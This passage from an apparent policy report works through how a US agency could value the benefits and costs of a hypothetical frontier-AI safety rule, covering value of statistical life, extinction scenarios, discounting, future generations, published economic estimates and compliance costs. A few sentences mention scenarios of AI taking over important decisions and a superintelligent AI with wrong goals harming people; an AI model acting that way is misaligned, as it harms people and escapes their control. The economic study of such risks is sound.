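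EPA then extended the change to other rules. National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that when EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, its analysis gave dollar figures for companies' savings but none for health. Opponents have challenged that repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a hostile account, reports that EPA no longer even estimates the number of lives saved, although its administrator, Lee Zeldin, had promised to keep considering them.

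Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer that EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades, after repeated outside reviews. They also point out that compliance costs are uncertain, yet EPA still reported those in dollars and discussed their uncertainty in six lines of the turbine analysis. Their objection seems right, because an uncertain benefit still has an expected value, and an agency that leaves it blank while totaling the costs invites readers to treat it as zero. Viscusi, in an email quoted by Newsday, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented".

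Federal agencies still use the VSL. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* describes a consensus on it that lasted for decades across administrations, and Transportation and HHS both issued their current figures in March 2026, two months after EPA's change. But that change is a bad precedent for Commerce. EPA had decades of health data on soot and still judged the resulting estimates too uncertain to express in dollars. A White House reviewer could reasonably ask why Commerce should be allowed to put a dollar value on forecasts of an event that has never happened.

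### The three tiers in dollars

Valuing each tier is simple multiplication. The extinction row counts about 340 million US residents, and a quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Tier | At $14 million per death | At HHS's low value | At HHS's high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 US deaths | $14 billion | $6.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 1 million US deaths | $14 trillion | $6.6 trillion | $21.5 trillion |
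| Human extinction, US residents only | $4.8 quadrillion | $2.2 quadrillion | $7.3 quadrillion |

Commerce would multiply these losses by the attributable risk reduction to get the rule's yearly benefit.

The table leaves out injuries and economic damage, which a real analysis would add. HHS values a year of healthy life at $726,000. If an attack killed 1,000 people and 5,000 survivors each lost one healthy year, counting those injuries would raise the total by $3.6 billion, or about a quarter.

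US gross domestic product is a little over $30 trillion a year. The middle tier is worth somewhat less than half a year's output, or about $41,000 per resident, which the country could in principle pay over time. The extinction tier is worth about 150 years of output.

### When everyone may die

The VSL is the rate at which willingness to pay rises with the risk of death, measured where the risk is small. That rate must fall as the risk grows, because people run short of money. A person who would pay $14 to avoid a 1 in a million risk of death might well pay $1,400 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk. At the same rate, that person would pay $140,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk and $14 million to avoid certain death. But American households own very roughly $600,000 per person, so most people could not pay anything close to $14 million. The country could not pay $4.8 quadrillion either, because that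 is more than 20 times everything its households own.

Economists can also ask how much people would have to be paid to accept a risk. Most people would refuse any amount in exchange for certain death, so $4.8 quadrillion is too little to compensate them, even though it is far more than they could pay to avoid it. Cost-benefit analysis usually justifies a policy that hurts some people by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That argument can't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

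Wage studies also measure the risk of one person dying, not of everyone dying together. A roofer who accepts a dangerous job expects that if he dies, his children will live on and inherit his savings. He couldn't expect that if everyone died. People might well pay more to reduce the risk of everyone dying together than to reduce an equal risk of only their own death, and the VSL doesn't include that difference.

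These objections count against $4.8 quadrillion as the price of extinction, but Commerce only needs to value the very small change the rule makes to each person's risk in a year. With the example's figures, the rule lowers everyone's yearly chance of dying by 1.9 in a million at the lower baseline probability and by 15 in a million at the higher one. EPA's textbook example uses 10 in a million. At $14 million per death, the reduction is worth about $26 a year to each person at the lower baseline and about $212 at the higher one, and most Americans could afford either amount. The $4.8 quadrillion is only an intermediate step, and Commerce would get the same total by adding up these individual sums.

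This reply is good enough for the example but weakens as the risk grows. If the yearly risk were Geoffrey Hinton's 1 in 95 and the rule removed the same 3.8 percent of it, the VSL would imply a payment of about $5,600 a year per person, or more than $22,000 for a family of four. Many families could not pay that much, so Commerce would have to use a lower value per unit of risk or present the VSL result as an upper limit on what people could pay.

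The reply also doesn't account for the risk being shared by everyone. Lowering each person's risk by 1.9 in a million prevents about 640 US deaths a year on average, and under the VSL this is worth the same as preventing 640 separate car deaths every year. Many people would consider a small chance of everyone dying worse, and economists disagree about how to average extremely large and extremely unlikely losses. Circular A-4 lets an agency adjust the VSL for the risk it is studying if it explains why. But Commerce has no good evidence for a particular premium, so it would be safer to use the standard value and mention the problem in the text.

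### American and foreign lives

Under the 2003 circular, an agency's main estimate covers benefits and costs to US citizens and residents. The agency may also report effects abroad, but separately. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the main estimate would include about 4 percent of the victims. Valuing all 8.2 billion lives at $14 million each gives about $115 quadrillion.

That figure uses an American VSL for people who mostly earn far less than Americans. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income over time. If Commerce applied the same rule across countries, and average income abroad were a sixth of the US level, a foreign life would count for about $2.3 million and the world total would fall to about $23 quadrillion. Economists can defend this as a description of what people can afford to pay, but it is repugnant as a statement about whose death matters more,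 and it would look especially bad in an analysis of human extinction. Commerce could avoid the problem by reporting the number of foreign deaths without assigning them a dollar value.

The 2023 revision gave agencies more room to count effects on foreigners abroad. In explaining the change, OMB (2023) wrote that the main analysis could often cover only domestic effects, but it listed cases where effects on foreigners abroad belong there too. One is when those effects serve as a proxy for US interests that are hard to measure directly. Another is when counting worldwide harm may persuade other governments to regulate too. AI catastrophes fit this second case fairly well, since Americans would gain if China adopted similar rules.

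Critics thought this would let agencies assume whatever foreign response suited them. The American Petroleum Institute and other groups called some of these links "extremely speculative", and a coalition of business organizations argued that other countries have a well-known incentive to enjoy the benefits without regulating. OMB agreed that an agency should check which response is likely in each case. Viscusi, a peer reviewer of the draft, wanted agencies to report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones. *Advice on Guidance*, another reviewer's comments, went further, recommending that the primary analysis cover only US citizens and residents within the country's borders.

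An AI rule can meet the narrower standard better than a climate rule can. A safeguard that protects people in India also protects people in Ohio, and Commerce can count the benefit to people in Ohio without predicting how India will respond.

### Deaths avoided decades from now

Agencies discount future costs and benefits, giving a dollar in a later year less weight than a dollar today. The 2003 circular requires agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate approximates how people trade spending now against spending later, and the higher rate estimates what private investment earns before tax. The 7 percent rate comes from Circular A-94, a 1992 document that OMB had replaced in 2023. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, reinstated the 1992 version.

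At a discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* received in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ today. The table applies this formula to one death avoided in 50 years, first with the VSL fixed at $14 million and then with the VSL growing at HHS's rate to about $24.4 million by then.

| Discount rate | Value today, fixed VSL | Value today, growing VSL |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (2023 revision) | $5.2 million | $9.1 million |
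| 3% (2003 circular) | $3.2 million | $5.6 million |
| 7% (2003 circular) | $475,000 | $830,000 |

With a fixed VSL, a death avoided in 50 years counts almost eleven times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent.

The usual defense of discounting is that money can grow. The government could invest $3.2 million today at 3 percent and have $14 million to spend on safety in 50 years. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, argue that this reasoning fails when the harm is irreversible, because no later investment can restore what is lost. They suggest a rate of zero for such cases. They also cite the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell, who object that a zero rate can lead an agency to postpone protection. If a life saved in any year counts the same, an agency could always save more lives by letting its money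 grow first. This objection is weaker for extinction, since an agency that waits too long cannot save anyone.

The discount rate matters less for the example rule than it appears to in the table. The rule costs $2 billion each year and lowers the risk in the same year, so discounting shrinks the cost and the benefit for 2040 by the same factor. The rate would matter more if early spending reduced later risk, for example by training auditors who would work mainly after 2050. It matters most when counting effects on people who have not been born yet.

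### People who would never be born

Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Circular A-4 accepts that later generations raise special ethical questions because they have no say in today's decisions. An agency whose rule affects them may add a calculation with a lower, but still positive, discount rate. This guidance fits problems such as nuclear waste, which, unlike extinction, affect how well later generations live but not whether they exist.

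Suppose Commerce counted them anyway, treating each birth as a gain of $14 million. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year. If that continued forever, the value today of all future US births would be:

| Discount rate | Fixed VSL | VSL growing at HHS's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.0 quadrillion | No limit |
| 2% | $2.5 quadrillion | $5.8 quadrillion |
| 3% | $1.7 quadrillion | $2.7 quadrillion |
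| 7% | $0.7 quadrillion | $0.9 quadrillion |

At a 3 percent discount rate and a fixed VSL, counting all future Americans adds only about a third to the $4.8 quadrillion for people alive now. At 1 percent with a growing VSL, the sum never stops rising, because the value of each birth grows faster than discounting shrinks it. With no discounting and a fixed VSL, a million years of births would be worth about $50 quintillion, and a yearly risk reduction of 1.9 in a million would be worth about $95 trillion, or three times annual US output. Any rule that reduced the risk of extinction at all would pass such an analysis, however wasteful the rule was.

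The arithmetic also assumes that people who never exist should count, and the VSL cannot support that assumption. The VSL comes from the choices of living people who want to go on living. Someone who never exists has no wages, savings or willingness to pay, so the method has no evidence to use. Whether such people should count is a question for population ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

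On the total view, a world is better the more well-being it contains, so preventing future good lives is a loss much like ending present ones. Its supporters can point out that most people accept that couples have a reason not to conceive a child who would know only suffering. If a bad life counts against creating someone, it seems odd that a good life would not count in favor. Supporters can also appeal to a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for some particular person, nobody could object to a policy that left a ruined country to people who would otherwise not have existed.

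Others hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. They argue that a person who is never conceived suffers nothing and has no complaint. This fits the common belief that choosing not to have children wrongs nobody, whereas the total view seems to give couples at least some reason to have them. The total view also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Philosophers have proposed many compromises, but each has some implication that most people find hard to accept.

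Extinction is the worst tier by far, even for someone who gives no weight to possible future people, because it kills everyone alive. People disagree about how much worse it is than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but lets humanity recover.

OMB would have to take a side in this dispute to give agencies a method, and it has not done so in either version of the circular. The draft of the 2023 revision came closest, with a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter and his co-authors welcomed the footnote but asked OMB to go further by setting a minimum time frame and treating future generations as a group in the analysis of who gains and loses. But a longer time frame would not give Commerce a way to value lives that never begin.

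Winter and colleagues note that the UK discount rate, by contrast, includes an allowance for the chance of an event so devastating that it wipes out the returns from all policies. The allowance makes sense for a bridge, whose expected benefits are lower if such an event could leave nobody to use it, but it is awkward for a rule meant to reduce the chance of catastrophe. The effect would be tiny in the example, where even the higher baseline probability would add only 0.04 percentage points to the discount rate.

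Commerce can measure part of the loss without settling the philosophical questions. Many living people care about their descendants or want humanity to continue, and they might pay something for that beyond what they would pay for their own safety. Economists measure such concerns with surveys, which Circular A-4 accepts with cautions about their design. The resulting figure would fit the method because it would reflect what people alive now would pay. But it would be fragile, because people's answers about extinction depend strongly on how the question is worded.

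### What Commerce could defend

The most defensible estimate would count only current U.S. residents, value their lives at the standard VSL with HHS's range around it, and multiply the total by the yearly change in risk. Commerce should show the result for each tier at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, and explain why a small change in each person's risk justifies using the VSL. It could put the $26 and $212 per person in the main text and the $4.8 quadrillion in an appendix, since readers who see the largest figure first may stop taking the analysis seriously.

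Commerce would report the number of foreign deaths in a separate table. It would describe the loss of later generations in words, as the circular allows for effects an agency cannot quantify, and explain that it left out a dollar figure because the answer would depend almost entirely on the discount rate and a disputed ethical theory. It could still include facts such as the 3.6 million births a year that would never take place. Leaving future generations out of the total can only understate the benefit of a rule that lowers the risk, and it would give opponents in court one less assumption to attack. Critics who think future people matter enormously would still find this timid.

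This approach would also work if a later administration restored the 2023 revision. Commerce could keep the domestic calculation, add foreign lives to its main estimate, and rerun the figures at a 2 percent discount rate.

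## Published estimates of what reducing AI risk is worth

Several economists and philosophers have multiplied small probabilities of catastrophe by the value of the lives at stake, and most of them conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention. Commerce could use some of their methods, especially for valuing lives. Their conclusions would not justify its rule, however, because each estimate assumes how much safety a given sum buys, which an agency has to show.

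### Posner and inverse cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, was one of the first to apply cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He studied asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner set aside superintelligent machines because they seemed to need decades of scientific advance.

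Posner called his main tool inverse cost-benefit analysis. He took what the government spends each year to avoid a disaster and divided it by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher than that, the government is probably spending too little.

Spending on asteroids was about $4 million a year. Posner valued the loss from an impact that killed everyone at $600 trillion, based on 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 150 million a year. That is close to scientists' estimates for an asteroid that large, so the spending looked about right. It looked too low for a smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, that loss is $3 quadrillion and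 the implied probability is 1 in 750 million a year, but scientists put the actual figure at about 1 in 250,000, which is 3,000 times higher.

The $50,000 comes from Posner's assumption that a life is worth one-hundredth as much when the risk of death is below 1 in a million. Parson found none of the arguments for this remotely persuasive. The assumption would not affect the example rule, because both of its baseline probabilities are well above that level.

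Posner made a similar calculation for a plague that kills 100 million Americans, which is closer to the AI misuse that Commerce would worry about. In a talk that Reason covered, he put the loss at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implies a probability of attack of 1 in 500,000.

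Parson objected that this method leaves out whether the spending works. Suppose that spending 1 percent more lowers the probability of a disaster by *a* percent. The best level of spending is then:

*E* = *a* × *P* × *L*

Here *P* is the probability that remains at that level of spending and *L* is the loss. Posner's method gives the right answer only if *a* is 1. His smaller asteroid has a 1 in 250,000 chance each year of causing a $3 quadrillion loss, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year. The government should spend $12 billion if *a* is 1, $120 million if *a* is 0.01, and nothing if the asteroid can't be stopped. Parson largely excused this problem because Posner used the method only to compare numbers that were far apart. But *a* has largely determined the later estimates for AI.

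### Shulman and Thornley's ten-year program

The study closest to an agency's own method is by Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They ask whether the US government should fund a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they estimate the benefit of the measures with this formula:

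*B* = Δ*p* × (5/9) × *N* × VSL / (1 + *r*)¹⁰

Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe over the decade. The fraction 5/9 is each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe, since the world has fewer than 9 billion people. *N* is the US population of 330 million and *r* is the discount rate. Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest VSL for 2021, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, compared with a cost of less than $400 billion.

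About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, a benefit of about $517 billion, so the argument does not depend on future generations. Shulman and Thornley think voters would find this argument more acceptable than one based on people who may never be born. They say the latter would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

They also chose several inputs that count against their conclusion. They assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and they use a risk reduction of 0.1 points, though they consider 0.5 a better estimate. At 0.5 points, with a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The cautious version has less room for error. It breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, and valuing each healthy year of life at $100,000 lowers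 the benefit to $412 billion, barely above the cost.

The 0.1-point assumption matters most, and it rests on a thought experiment. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be true, but it restates the assumption without giving any evidence that an agency could put in a public record.

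The program would also spend little on AI. Shulman and Thornley itemize about $320 billion of costs, mostly for vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion, or about 3 percent, which would pay for research and policy work but not for companies to comply with a rule.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that agencies should count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including a concern for humanity's future. As an illustration, if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion, not far below the example rule's $2 billion compliance cost. There is some precedent in a 2010 rule on disability access, for which the Justice Department considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

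### Jones and the comparison with Covid-19

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of gross domestic product (GDP) a country should spend on reducing this risk. He starts from Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so spending on a similar scale might make sense.

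Jones admits that the comparison has limits and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount for Covid-19. A more important difference for a regulator is that people in 2020 knew staying home would reduce infections, but nobody knows of an equally reliable way to reduce the risk from advanced AI.

His basic calculation is simple. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over ten years, that is about 12 percent of GDP a year for removing the whole risk. Jones then builds a model in which a person divides income between consumption and safety. If *s* is the share spent on safety, the best choice satisfies:

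*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

*η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent (*a* in Parson's objection). *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If *η* is 0.01, *δ* is 1 percent and *V* is 180, the right side is 1.8 percent.

For his main results, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction that occurs once, after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows the best level of spending in his March 2025 draft when he changes one input at a time.

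| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

These percentages look too high, even on Jones's own inputs. In the main case, ten years of spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, four times as much. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only 12 percent of GDP a year.

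The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but seems to count ten years of spending as if it were one year's. If the full cost were counted, the main case would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents in benefits. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the draft's conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases. An agency would want to redo the calculation before citing that figure.

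This follows from how little Jones assumes that money achieves, and does not mean that spending on AI safety is a waste. On his main assumptions, $20 billion spent over a decade would remove about 0.02 percent of the extinction risk. The example rule costs developers the same amount over the same period and is assumed to remove 3.8 percent, about 160 times as much. Either figure could be wrong, and the first few billion dollars might well reduce risk far more than a formula designed for trillions implies. But a critic who used Jones's figure and a supporter who used the example's would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on the value of life and the probability of extinction.

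### Faster growth, longer lives and the curvature of utility

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility is a measure of well-being, and often describe it with a number, *γ*, which is higher when the benefit shrinks faster.

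In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the growth is worth more than the lives at risk:

*δ* × *v* < *g*

The yearly risk is *δ*, the growth rate is *g*, and the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *v*. Jones estimates that *v* is about 6 in the United States today. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

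If *γ* is 1, utility and *v* both equal 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's. *v* then reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about one in three. If *γ* is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and *v* is 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted an extinction risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit on *v* falls to 5, below today's value, and society should not start.

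This happens because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With a *γ* of 2, a person's utility is 6 today, would be 6.5 if their consumption doubled, and could never exceed 7 however much they consumed. Even infinite wealth would raise utility by only a sixth, which is a small gain for risking one's life.

In Jones's second model, extinction is a single risk taken at the start, and AI can lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in each case. Halving mortality means people live to 200 on average instead of 100.

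| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do. Developers who oppose a rule would therefore have a stronger argument in delayed cures than in lost income. Commerce would have to count both as forgone benefits.

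Later work mostly supports caution. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds economic growth that does not come from advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because people would get richer anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares several scenarios in which AI takes over important decisions. In their model, a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would accept the risk only if utility had no upper limit, and even then would pay heavily for safety.

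Commerce would not need to choose a value for *γ*. The example rule changes each person's risk by a few in a million a year, and the standard VSL already reflects what people would pay for a change that small. *γ* matters for deciding whether to develop advanced AI at all, a question no agency is likely to include in a regulatory impact analysis.

### Whether the results follow from assumed probabilities

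Critics can fairly say that multiplying an enormous loss by a made-up probability will produce a large number, and Posner's accelerator calculation illustrates the problem. Some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner estimated the project's net benefit at $400 million before counting this risk. He then subtracted about $500 million for the risk, using a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, so the project failed the cost-benefit test. Parson showed that with an upper limit from European physicists, 1 in 500 million, the risk would cost only $10 million and the project would pass. When The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard physicists about Posner's figures in 2005, they unanimously rejected them.

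The AI papers rely on numbers of this kind too. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in his simpler growth model "completely made up", though he includes them only to illustrate the trade-off. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which estimates the benefit of halving all catastrophic risks from human activity, acknowledges that most studies in the field rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If such a system often had reason to cooperate, extinction would be less likely, but the value of avoiding it would not change.

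Shulman and Thornley have a partial reply, because their formula does not include the baseline probability. They estimate a 1.85 percent chance of a global catastrophe per decade, based on Toby Ord's figures, but they use it to show that the danger is serious. The estimate implies that each American has about a 1 percent risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. A lower baseline probability would still weaken their case, because it would make the assumed 0.1-point reduction much less credible. To achieve that reduction, the program would need to eliminate about 5 percent of the 1.85 percent catastrophe risk. If the catastrophe risk were ten times smaller, the program would need to eliminate more than half of it.

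Jones ran his model 10 million times, drawing the extinction risk at random from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other main inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

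The simulations show which inputs matter, but the 65 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that heavy spending is justified. Over ten years, the superforecasters' rate of 1 in 20,000 a year comes to 0.05 percent, which is lower than 97 percent of the values he drew. With that risk and his other main inputs, the optimal spending in his model is zero. The AI experts' rate comes to 0.4 percent over ten years, just high enough to justify some spending in the model. All of these results use the equation that seems to undercount the cost, so the simulated averages are probably too high.

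### What Circular A-4 would still require

The next table separates the inputs that an agency could take from published evidence from those the authors chose.

| Study | Inputs with outside evidence | Inputs the author chose | What it values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner on asteroids | Frequency of impacts, current spending | Lower value of life for very small risks | Current level of spending |
| Shulman and Thornley | VSL, population, discount rates, many program costs | Reduction of 0.1 points | A spending program, about 3% of it for AI |
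| Jones on spending | VSL, consumption per person | Size of the risk, share that spending can remove, effect of spending | Safety spending of any kind |
| Jones on growth | Value of a year of life, past growth | Growth and risk from AI, fall in mortality, *γ* | Whether to use advanced AI |

Shulman and Thornley come closest to following Circular A-4. They count only American lives, as the 2003 version calls for in the main estimate, and they use its discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Commerce could use their formula and update the value of a statistical life. Jones discounts at about 1 percent a year in his spending model, so an agency would have to rerun it at 3 and 7 percent. The study of halving all catastrophic risks would take more work to adapt, because its main case counts future generations over a million years and does not discount.

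None of these estimates measures the value of a particular rule. Jones's 1 percent of GDP would be about $300 billion a year, but a rule costing $2 billion would still waste that money if it did not reduce the risk. A government with a research budget can also fund the most promising projects first and drop those that fail, while developers would have to pay for every audit the rule requires, whether or not it found anything.

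To use one of these studies to analyze the example rule, Commerce would have to replace the assumed effect of spending with its own estimate of the risk reduction attributable to the rule. Shulman and Thornley's single figure of 0.1 points combines baseline probability, coverage, compliance, effectiveness and displacement, which Commerce would have to estimate separately. Little is known about how much it costs to reduce the risk. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (AI Impacts, 2016), an older and very rough estimate, puts the yearly cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percent between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. If that means 0.01 percentage points, the benefit to US residents at the example's VSL would be about $480 billion, which is more than 400 times the low end of the cost range and about a seventh of the high end.

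Commerce would also have to analyze the parts of the rule separately, because their benefits overlap. Shulman and Thornley give an example from pandemics, with invented numbers. Either safer research or early detection alone would halve a 1 percent risk, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. Once the government has adopted one, adding the other reduces the risk by only 0.25 points. Valuing a whole package at once can hide a part that is not worth its cost. Under Circular A-4, agencies should look for such parts by comparing stricter and looser versions of a rule.

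Shulman and Thornley's strongest argument for an agency is about pandemics, because the probability and the loss both come from the historical record. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. They still have to argue that the measures would achieve this reduction.

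## Counting the costs: compliance, delay and forgone benefits

Besides imposing compliance costs, the example rule would delay some models and discourage developers from making others. The benefits lost as a result are also a cost of the rule. Agencies usually estimate compliance spending reasonably well, but these forgone benefits are harder to estimate and could easily be larger. Most of the loss would fall on the people who would have used the models.

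### What compliance would cost

To project compliance costs, agencies normally count the companies a rule covers, estimate the staff time and equipment each will need, and multiply by wages and prices. The table does this for ten developers, using invented inputs that produce the example's $2 billion a year.

| Item | Assumption for each developer | Cost per developer | Cost for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
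| Testing staff | 150 people working 2,000 hours at $200 an hour | $60 million | $600 million |
| Testing compute | Four models, each using 5 million chip-hours at $2.50 | $50 million | $500 million |
| Security | 120 people at the same rate, plus $36 million of equipment | $84 million | $840 million |
| Outside audit | Work beyond the audit that Illinois requires | $5 million | $50 million |
| Reporting | 5,000 hours at $200 an hour | $1 million | $10 million |

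Testing and security make up 97 percent of the total, so a better estimate of reporting hours would barely change it. The wage assumed for testers matters much more. If only senior researchers at $600 an hour could run the tests, the cost of testing staff would triple and the rule would cost $3.2 billion a year. Commerce should price computing time at its value in the next best use, even when a developer owns the chips, because the developer can't use a chip to serve customers while it runs safety tests.

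The closest official figure is far smaller because it covers only paperwork. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It would have required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report every quarter on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or one two-thousandth of the example rule's cost. The proposal never became a final rule, and it would not have required companies to run any tests.

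The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act comes closer to estimating the cost of the compliance work itself. It estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk AI system comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Such a system cost about €170,000, so the total is between 5 and 9 percent of its price. The same share of a $1 billion model would be roughly $50 million to $85 million. This is only a rough check, because the Commission had in mind products such as software for screening job applicants, and lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later.

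State estimates are even less useful. California's legislative fiscal analyses estimate a bill's cost to the state budget, not to developers. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated business costs for draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. It expected about 52,000 businesses to spend $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 each, but most of them have nothing as valuable to protect as a frontier model's weights. Commerce would do better to ask developers for staffing plans and invoices and, since developers have a reason to overstate their costs, to compare their answers with the prices auditors charge in Illinois from 2028.

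The $2 billion also excludes the government's spending. If Commerce hired 200 examiners at $250,000 each, including overhead, that would add $50 million a year. Fines would add nothing, because they move money from developers to the Treasury without using up resources.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of what users lose

Economists measure a buyer's gain from a product as consumer surplus, the most the buyer would pay minus the price. Someone who would pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant but pays $20 gains $80. If serving that customer costs the developer $5, the developer gains $15 in producer surplus. Together they gain $95 a month, although revenue is only $20.

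Revenue can also overstate the benefit to customers. When a customer switches between two equally good $20 subscriptions, the second developer's revenue rises by $20 but the customer is no better off. But subscription revenue leaves out any value people get from using a free version.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure consumer surplus directly by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. Users wanted $98 on average, which for about 82 million adult users comes to roughly $97 billion a year. The leading developers' US revenue from these products in 2024 was about $7 billion. Survey answers like these are unreliable because few people have had to name such a price, but the gap is too wide for survey error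 to explain easily.

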